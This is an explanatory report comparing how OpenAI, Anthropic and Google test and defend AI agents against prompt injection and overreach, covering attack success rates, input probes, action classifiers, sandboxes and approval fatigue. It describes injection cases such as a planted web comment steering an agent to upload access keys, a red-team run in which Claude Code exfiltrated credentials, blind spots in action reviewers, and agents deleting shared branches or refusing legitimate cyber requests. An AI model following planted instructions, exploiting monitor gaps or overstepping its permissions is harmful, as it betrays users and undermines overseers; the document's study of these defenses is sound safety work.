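OpenAI acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remained after the repairs. It says it launched anyway because the remaining attacks typically took a lot of preparation, depended on either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several surfaces, and were often hard to reproduce.

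Some of these reasons are better than others. The need for preparation protects most people, because an attacker cannot send an attack tailored to one victim to a thousand inboxes. It protects a company's finance department less, since a single success there may justify weeks of work. The need for permissive instructions is a doubtful safeguard in a product that OpenAI advertises as "built to handle everything", because such a product encourages broad instructions. And an attack that works only occasionally is still worth repeating if failed attempts do the attacker no harm and nobody notices them.

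OpenAI also tested how dots behave when no attacker is involved, including whether a dot respects permissions that change partway through a job. Some of these tests gave the model simulated deadlines up to a year away, to see whether having more time was enough to make it behave worse.

### Anthropic's results by surface

Anthropic publishes separate results for coding, computer use and browser use, so readers can see where a model is weak. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, across all the agent safety tests was in resisting prompt injection on these three surfaces.

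The newer model's improvement is clearest in the browser tests without safeguards, where the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for the older model to 3.70% for the newer one. But auto mode cut the older model's rate by a factor of nearly 400, which almost erased the difference between the two. A company with good safeguards can therefore release a fairly vulnerable model and still report very low attack success rates for its product. The model's vulnerability matters again when an attacker gets past the safeguards or a customer builds on the model without them.

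In coding, 0.56% of attempts to hijack Opus 5 succeeded. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, gives 0.41% for that model and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, also with 200 attempts per scenario. Fable 5 is the general-use version of Mythos 5, with tighter limits on cybersecurity and biology. If the tests were the same, Opus 5 was slightly easier to hijack than Fable 5, which was released a month earlier.

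Safety doesn't always improve from one model to the next within the same line. Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in coding, so it seems to have done worse there than Mythos Preview, its predecessor. Yet Mythos 5 had the best result of any model up to that point on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a buyer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the apparent decline.

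The figures for computer use are the least reliable. They come from only 14 scenarios, and because of the mislabeled test runs, Opus 5's original card reported a rate without thinking that was about one-ninth of the correct figure.

Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June 2026, resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 did. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. Its card also covers a live bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for the weaknesses they find. A bounty has an advantage over a fixed set of scenarios because participants choose where to attack and earn money only if they succeed. Its results are harder to express as a percentage, since the number of people who tried and gave up is often unknown.

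Google has published less. In an early 2026 comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic gave attack success rates for repeated attempts and with safeguards switched on and off. Google reported only relative improvements, which show that Gemini has become harder to hijack but not how often attacks still work. Google named its outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the research organization Apollo. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's practice by giving results for Astra at one, ten and 15 attempts.

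### Do the tests cover the product or only the model?

Most published scores are for something between a bare model and the product people use. The ChatGPT agent scores were for the model alone. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests and most of its alignment tests without the production safeguards, but it ran Gray Swan's benchmark with safeguards on.

Tests of the bare model are easier to repeat, but much of an agent's safety depends on its tools, its permissions and the rules about asking the user. The weaknesses that human testers found in dots came partly from outside the model, and OpenAI could address them by rewriting a policy without retraining Astra.

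OpenAI's tests of dots came closer to testing the whole product than its tests of ChatGPT agent had. The email attacks targeted a model with the dots confirmation policy, and the human testers worked in realistic workspaces. OpenAI does not specify whether its automated filters and monitors were also running during the two email tests, in which no attack succeeded. If they were off, the model resisted the attacks without them, and the product should be safer still. If they were on, they were partly responsible for the result.

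A new harness can also break a safeguard that worked in the old one. OpenAI tested its defenses against cybersecurity misuse by running Astra in both the Codex and dots harnesses. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. This kind of check takes little work, and without it a developer would be relying on results from a different product.

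Even a careful product test covers a small part of what users will do. The human testers covered four kinds of work, but a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's employees filled some of this gap by using their own dots before the launch, and the company used records of their work to test another of its safeguards. But employees are more likely than most customers to understand what an agent should not do, and attackers had little reason to target a product that was not yet public.

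Test results also apply only to the version tested. The dots tests used GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released a successor in November. In the overview of the successor's card, OpenAI acknowledges regressions in jailbreak resistance (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Jailbreaks are a different attack from prompt injection, but the regressions show that resistance can decline from one model to the next. A developer that changes the model inside an agent therefore needs to rerun the agent's tests.

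### Who decides, and what would stop a release?

OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release an agent. For dots, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The group and the leadership both had an internal report with details that OpenAI left out of the public version, including some that attackers could have used. Outside testers contributed findings, but the company making the decision stood to earn money from the product.

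OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. When a model reaches a threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards, in some cases before employees may use the model. Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and dots inherited that classification. The framework does not track prompt injection, so a bad injection score does not trigger these requirements. OpenAI based its case for launching dots on how difficult the remaining attacks were, not on an attack success rate below a preset limit.

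Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also covers catastrophic risks. Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic released the model anyway, with cybersecurity filters strict enough to block some harmless requests.

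Even where formal thresholds exist, it can be hard to say what test result would cross them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's judgments about risk categories are "ultimately a function of vibes". Scores rose again in the biology tests of Anthropic's November model, and the company again concluded that they were not high enough to matter. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know in advance what score would change that conclusion. Developers have even more reason to specify this for prompt injection, which has no formal threshold.

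In practice, bad test results have led to changes around the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its memory off and its terminal restricted. Failures that testers found in dots prompted a new confirmation policy. When GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, proved easier to jailbreak in some tests, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse and released both. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

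Stricter rules apply to a model's use inside the company. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a model before employees start using it. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules until the work complied. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the wider system of separate checks during research, internal use and public release. A company can accept an early block more easily than a late one, because no customers are waiting and no launch date has been announced.

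Bad results may have stopped other releases, but these cases would not show it, because developers publish system cards for products that they launch. An agent that failed its tests badly enough would not launch, or would launch months later with better scores, so the public record would look much the same whether OpenAI had held back several agents or none.

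## Which safeguards check what the agent reads and what it is about to do?

A planted instruction harms the user only if it reaches the model, the model follows it, and the harness carries out the resulting tool call. Developers try to stop it at each point. A detector called a probe inspects incoming content for planted instructions. Training makes the model less likely to follow any that get through. A separate model called an action classifier can block a harmful tool call before it runs.

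Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade a software library by following the guide on the library's website. Below the guide, a stranger has posted a comment designed to make the agent upload the project's access keys to an outside server. When the agent opens the page, the probe scans it and adds a warning if it recognizes the attack. The model then reads the page and any warning, and its training should lead it to follow only the guide. If it also follows the comment, it proposes to upload the keys. The action classifier compares the upload with the developer's request and blocks it because nothing in the request calls for it.

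The keys leave the project only if all three safeguards fail. The probability of that depends on how often each one fails and whether they tend to fail on the same attacks.

### Training the model to resist

Training happens before release and affects every task. Anthropic prepared Claude for browser use by placing prompt injections in simulated web content during reinforcement learning. It rewarded the model for recognizing them and refusing to comply, even when they appeared urgent or authoritative. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks. Google has trained Gemini on known attacks, and *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes further techniques that steer the model toward the user's instructions and away from those on the page.

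Resistance trained into a model needs no extra check on each action, and it protects companies that build their own agents without the developer's probes and classifiers. But changing it takes another round of training, and no one can inspect a model to find out which attacks it will resist. Chrome has other defenses around its model because, according to Parker, a model that reads untrusted web content is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection.

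### Probes on incoming content

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages, command output and other tool results before they enter the agent's prompt. When the probe finds a likely attack, it leaves the content in place but adds a warning that tells the model to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. A false alarm does little damage because the agent can still use the content. However, the probe stops a real attack only if the model follows the warning. Chrome's stricter detector examines every page while the main model plans its next step, and stops the agent from acting on content that it classifies as a deliberate attack.

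Probes vary widely in how much they help, so a buyer who learns only that a product has one knows little about its protection. In Anthropic's July tests, probes cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. An earlier generation of safeguards in the company's Chrome extension lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. After Anthropic improved the detectors and the product's response to detections, the rate fell to 1.4%.

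Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser agent, built a detector to find attacks in cluttered, real web pages. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier benchmarks consist mainly of simple, single-line attacks and lack harmless pages that are hard to tell from malicious ones. Their benchmark has 14,719 samples, 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing. They took anonymized text from real websites, wrapped it in realistic page code, and added harmless elements that resemble attacks to every sample. Only some samples also contain a real attack, so a detector that reacts to anything suspicious would raise many false alarms.

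Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 models on this benchmark and report state-of-the-art results for their detector, also called BrowseSafe. Large reasoning models can detect attacks too, but they are slow enough to spoil browsing. Many also produce no adjustable score, so an operator can't accept slightly more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. The comparison favors BrowseSafe somewhat, because its training samples and the test samples came from the same process. The benchmark is also static, so the results don't cover adaptive attackers.

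### How auto mode checks actions

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic worries that many have stopped reading them. In auto mode, an action classifier makes the decision instead.

Some actions skip the classifier. The agent can read and search files because this changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because the developer can review those edits. Commands that the user has specifically allowed also run unchecked, although auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier checks everything else, including other commands, web requests, connected tools and changes to files outside the project, so it would check the upload in the library example.

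The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. A persuasive but wrong justification from the agent therefore cannot influence the verdict, and the planted comment, which arrives in a tool result, never enters the classifier's prompt. The classifier can still tell that uploading access keys isn't part of upgrading a library. However, it cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

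Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The classifier assesses an action regardless of its cause, so it can stop overreach as well as prompt injection. Anthropic tuned it mainly for overreach and honest mistakes, using incidents from its own offices. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server.

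The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning before it answers. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, real cases of overreach, and synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreach missed (of 52) | Data theft missed (of 1,000) |
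|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. It can't catch dangerous actions that the filter missed, because it only examines actions the filter has flagged. Requiring two checks to agree before blocking always reduces false alarms and increases misses, while letting either check block alone has the opposite effect.

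The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

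Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now has instructions never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has said. Anthropic also gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, after the research organization Apollo found attacks that it missed. Apollo then retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a stress test of 128 scenarios, summarized in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of overreaching actions, though this figure includes actions that never reach the classifier.

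### Auto-review in Codex and dots

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, is used with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. Codex works freely inside the sandbox. When it needs to go outside, for instance to contact a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow the action, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

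According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer is meant to block actions that send private data or credentials to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, weaken security in broad or lasting ways, or destroy things the user could not easily restore. The reviewer may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only lookups. It could therefore confirm that a job number came from a real search, but it can also be exposed to text that a stranger planted. OpenAI's red-teaming found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues are working on these cases but do not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

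On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions in which a prompt injection led the agent to try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision to allow them. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials, since people sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

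These rates cover only actions that reach the reviewer. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of browser and tool attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without Auto-review and 5.83% succeeded with it. Nearly a third of the attacks that would have worked still did, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewer's 99.3% catch rate. One possible explanation is that some of the harmful actions did not count as crossing the sandbox boundary. The test used Trajectory's own browser connection, without the safeguards in OpenAI's browser extension. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

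For dots, OpenAI gave the reviewer additional instructions and tested it in two ways. To measure misses, it took records of work by employees' dots and had GPT-6 Astra make small edits that turned a permitted action into a forbidden one, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. This produced 30 cases in each of six categories:

- disclosing private data
- destructive actions
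- spending money or entering agreements
- misusing credentials or weakening security
- unauthorized messages
- ambiguous authorization, where the reviewer could wrongly conclude that the user had agreed

To measure unnecessary denials, OpenAI replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees.

The reviewer performed "generally well" but was slightly weaker on ambiguous authorization. Anthropic similarly found that its classifier usually recognizes danger but misreads consent. The categories are too small to show much more. Even if the reviewer had caught all 30 cases in a category, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. But OpenAI designed the cases to be difficult and often borderline, so the miss rate on them probably overstates the rate in ordinary use.

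### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google gives its checker less information than the other two do. In Chrome, one Gemini model reads web pages and plans the next action, and a separate model called the User Alignment Critic decides whether that action serves the user's stated goal. If the user wants a T-shirt and the planned action opens a page of bank statements, the Critic should veto it. The planning model then gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

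The Critic sees only a description of the proposed action, not the unfiltered web page, so Parker concludes that an attacker cannot poison it "directly from the web". An attacker could still influence it indirectly, because the model that proposes the action has read the page. Parker gives no miss or false alarm rates for the Critic, so readers cannot compare its accuracy with that of auto mode or Auto-review.

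| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Most actions other than reading, project edits and specifically allowed commands | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Each planned browser action |
| Basis for judging the user's wishes | User's messages | User's messages | User's stated goal |
| Receives web pages and other tool results | No | Yes | No |
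| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% (real cases) | 9.7% (synthetic cases) | None |

The two miss rates do not show that Auto-review is better, because the test cases came from different sources and may differ in difficulty.

### Do layers multiply protection?

The usual argument for using several safeguards is that an attack must get past all of them. If a probe misses 10% of attacks and an action classifier misses 10%, only 1% should get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares this strategy, known as defense in depth, to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. In its numerical example, the chance that every protection fails is one in ten billion, assuming they fail independently.

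Without that assumption, the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed)

The last factor equals the classifier's ordinary miss rate only if attacks that get past the probe are no harder for the classifier to detect than other attacks. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 attacks and each check misses 100. If 50 of the attacks look so ordinary that neither check can detect them, and each check misses another 50 of the remaining 950 at random, then both checks miss those 50 plus about 3 of the others (950 × (50 ÷ 950)²).

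| Invented case | Probe misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Half of the failures shared | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| All failures shared | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Testing each check by itself would give the same result in all three cases. Further work on the checks may also achieve little. In the middle case, about 51 attacks would still get through even if the developer halved the random misses of both checks.

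Checks on what the agent reads and checks on what it is about to do could easily both fail on the planted email that hid a deadline notice, since neither the message nor the action it caused looked unusual.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Four of the safeguards were language models that judged each action, and a fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the action's text for dangerous patterns. Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but the actual overlap was 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% of actions got past both the rules and one of these models, about what independence would predict.

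Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the two language models, this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added roughly a third of a layer. The rules and one model together were equivalent to about two layers. All six pairs of language models failed together more often than chance would explain, including pairs from different companies, so using a second checker from another company doesn't eliminate shared failures.

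A check's accuracy when tested alone was also a poor guide to its value when combined with other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, under a stricter count that treats referring an action to a human as a miss. But the extra rules caught nothing that any combination of three language models had missed.

Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the fixed rules can look for an action that none of them covers. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from outside their usual domain. Language models miss some of the same cases, partly because those cases are hard for any checker. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. The results still support combining different kinds of safeguard, such as a model's judgment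 with a sandbox or with Chrome's fixed limits on which sites an agent may use.

Anthropic argues that auto mode's probe and classifier fail independently because the probe checks incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. The classifier doesn't see tool results, so text planted in them can't influence both safeguards. This removes one shared cause of failure, but it doesn't help when both the text and the action look ordinary. The classifier's miss rate on attacks that get past the probe would settle whether the two fail independently, but neither the engineering post nor the injection results in the system card include it.

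The card allows a rough test of whether the probe and the trained model fail independently. If they do, the probe should remove about the same share of successful attacks for every model. In the coding test, it removed 68% for Opus 5, 70% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for Sonnet 5, which fits independence well. For Mythos 5, it removed only 9%. That may be chance, because only about 36 of 8,000 attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without the probe. But it could also mean that the few attacks that succeed against a strong model are mostly ones the probe misses too.

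Human reviewers caught few of the dangerous commands that an automated check missed in an Anthropic coding study. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode, the automated check, blocked 937 (89%). Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six. If human and automated failures were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

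The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage anything of their own, and a careful engineer would probably do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### False alarms, delay and cost

At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 independent harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^200). The fast filter alone, with a rate of 8.5%, would wrongly block about 17 of them. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed. The session goes back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

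Most blocks may well be false alarms even with an accurate classifier, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. At Anthropic's published rates for overreach, the classifier would block about eight of those ten and about 40 harmless actions. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks could reasonably start to distrust the correct ones.

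Too many interruptions can also make a product less safe. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switch to a mode without a sandbox or grant very broad permissions, and that a sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. A classifier that misses 17% of overreach may therefore prevent more harm than a stricter one that users turn off.

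Adding layers of checks increases false alarms when any one of them can block an action. Two checks that each wrongly block 1% of actions will together wrongly block almost 2% if their errors are unrelated. Independent checks therefore help against attacks but cause more interruptions.

Each check also takes time and computing power. Auto mode saves both by reasoning only about actions the fast filter has flagged, and its second stage reuses nearly all the processing from the first. Chrome runs its injection detector at the same time as the planning model so that the user doesn't have to wait for each in turn. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier in August 2026. OpenAI bears a "significant compute cost" for a separate system that monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behavior.

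Cost and delay also limit how good a checker can be. OpenAI found in tests that more powerful models were better at recognizing risks and users' intentions, but in April 2026 Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. In the sample of 10,000 actions, Codex had to wait for Auto-review's decision 720 times.

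## What is the agent kept from doing, and when must it ask?

Training, probes and action classifiers all rely on a model to recognize danger, and each misses some. Developers therefore also set limits in ordinary software, which hold even when an attacker has completely deceived the model. A coding agent without a network connection can't upload a project's access keys, even if a planted comment has led it to try. Within those limits, most products make the agent ask the user before certain actions. Approval is the weaker protection, because people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

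### Sandboxes and restricted networks

On a developer's own computer, the operating system confines Codex to a sandbox. By default, commands that Codex runs can change files only in the current workspace and cannot use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including the one that holds the project's version history.

During setup, the cloud version of Codex has network access to install software, along with any passwords or keys the user has supplied for that purpose. OpenAI's system removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent then runs offline unless the user turns the network on. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't get those secrets, and can't send data out while the network is off.

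Anthropic sets each product's limits according to its expected users. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can judge a command, so its sandbox blocks network access and changes outside it but lets the user make exceptions. Claude Cowork is for office workers, who usually can't judge a command, so it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has selected and not the user's passwords. A user can also let the agent change files in a folder but not delete them, which limits the damage from both overreach and attacks.

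In an internal exercise in February 2026, a red-teamer tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. Model-based safeguards check for departures from what the user wants, but these instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of reach. Auto mode's newer rule against sending secrets outside, whatever the user has said, would cover this case, but it still depends on a classifier recognizing the action.

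Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands, but Anthropic warns that file tools and connected tools still run outside it, directly on the user's computer. To confine those tools too, developers have to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

Network limits can also be too loose. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make Claude send a Cowork user's documents to an attacker, even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic fixed the flaw and now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function available there. For the same reason, a sandbox that allows email can't stop a hijacked agent from putting private data in an ordinary-looking message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

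### Limits on accounts and websites

A browser agent needs internet access, so its developer has to restrict which accounts and sites it can use. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, had a logged-out mode in which the agent could not use the user's sign-ins. In that mode, text planted on a shopping page might still have skewed a product comparison, but it could not have made the agent read the user's email.

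In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) reports that Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommended Atlas's logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison praises the logged-out mode but thinks almost no user should have to make the security decision of when to use it.

Atlas's agent also could not run code in the browser, download files or open other apps, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved browser agents into ChatGPT and Codex. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads among the improvements, so at least one of the old limits no longer applies.

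Some products block categories of website. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known piracy sites as blocked, and says the agent asks permission before opening financial sites. Blocking categories offers little protection against prompt injection, because a stranger can post malicious instructions in a comment on a reputable site. Anthropic also expects that it has missed some sites in the blocked categories. Company administrators can limit the agent to sites they have approved.

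Google's design for Chrome adapts the limit to each task. Parker describes a read-only list of sites whose content the agent may see and a writable list of sites where it may also click and type. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients added to a supermarket cart, the recipe site belongs on the read-only list and the supermarket on the writable one. If planted text on the recipe page directs the agent to the user's bank, Chrome checks whether the bank is relevant to the task before opening it, and should refuse. Advertisements that the recipe page loads from unrelated sites never reach the model. The agent could still put the wrong items in the cart, because it has permission to act at the supermarket.

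Chrome's software enforces the lists, but a model decides which sites belong on them. Like the User Alignment Critic, that model does not see web content, but it can still make mistakes. Another check stops the agent from opening web addresses it composed itself unless they are already public, because such an address could carry private data to an attacker. Google first launched a simpler version that tracked only the writable sites.

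It isn't always clear whether software enforces a rule or the model is left to follow it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that the agent may never take, including purchases, account creation and permanent deletions. The list also forbids following instructions from emails or web content, which is what attackers use prompt injection to make the agent do. No software can reliably enforce that, so at least this prohibition must depend on the model and its classifiers. The guide also describes a mode in which nothing checks the agent's actions automatically, and there the model's training is probably the main safeguard for several of the other prohibitions.

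### Which actions need approval?

Products differ in what they ask about and in how easily a user can turn the questions off.

| Product | What needs the user's approval by default | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, at launch | Purchases, emails and other actions with outside effects | No setting described |
| Gemini in Chrome | Banking, medical and other sensitive sites; signing in with saved passwords; purchases, payments and messages | No setting described |
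| Claude in Chrome | Financial sites, granting authorizations, entering sensitive information | "Skip all approvals" removes most other checks |
| Claude Code | Actions for which the user has written an "ask" rule; a classifier reviews most others | Bypass mode |
| Codex | Changes outside the workspace, network access, destructive actions in connected apps | A "never ask" setting, or full access, which also removes the sandbox |

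Chrome's approvals vary in reliability. The browser checks sensitive sites against a fixed list, and the model never has direct access to saved passwords. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", which suggests that a model has to recognize when to pause.

Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except at organizations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law, where sessions still start in manual mode. When a script runs Claude Code with nobody present, it denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance. Rules that forbid an action outright apply in every mode, including bypass mode. Anthropic says the program enforces these rules, so a prompt cannot change them.

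In Codex, a user can turn off approval requests and keep the sandbox. The agent then can't get permission to do anything outside the sandbox, which is inconvenient but safe. Full access removes both protections. OpenAI labels that option dangerous and advises against it.

Some products require continuous supervision instead of separate approvals. When ChatGPT agent worked in a sensitive place, such as an email or bank account, its watch mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Atlas had a similar mode. The day after launch, Willison tried it on GitHub and on a bank's website and switched to another application, but the agent kept working. This was only one person's trial, and OpenAI may not have classified GitHub as sensitive, but the feature was meant for sites like a bank's.

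Even when watch mode works, the user has to sit and watch, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. An always-on agent such as a dot can't depend on it. OpenAI instead has users define in advance what a dot may do on its own.

### Do people read what they approve?

By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from its earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests.

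Better evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference is unrelated to safety, since people often reject a plan because they want a different result. Still, it shows that users do read and object when asked about the whole task.

In Anthropic's study, paid testers rejected about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Auto mode's detection rate stayed the same throughout. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check beats people, but the testers' decline is what one would expect if frequent requests become routine, and the test's low stakes alone don't explain it.

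Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Many users have switched off at least some requests for approval. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals that people click through may create only an "illusion of oversight".

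Experienced users have partly shifted from approving each action to intervening when the work goes off course. Anthropic found that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This approach depends on users noticing problems in time, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups.

### Asking less often

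Developers usually address approval fatigue by having the agent ask only about decisions that deserve attention. A sandbox removes many questions because actions inside it can do little harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Automated review removes most of the remaining questions. In the Codex sample from Trębacz and colleagues, it left the user three questions instead of 720.

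A product can also replace many small questions with one larger one. In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, the agent proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, the agent works within it and asks again only before using additional sites or taking sensitive steps. Users reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that people may think carefully about this kind of question. However, the user approves the plan before the agent has read anything, so the user can't learn from it what the agent will encounter.

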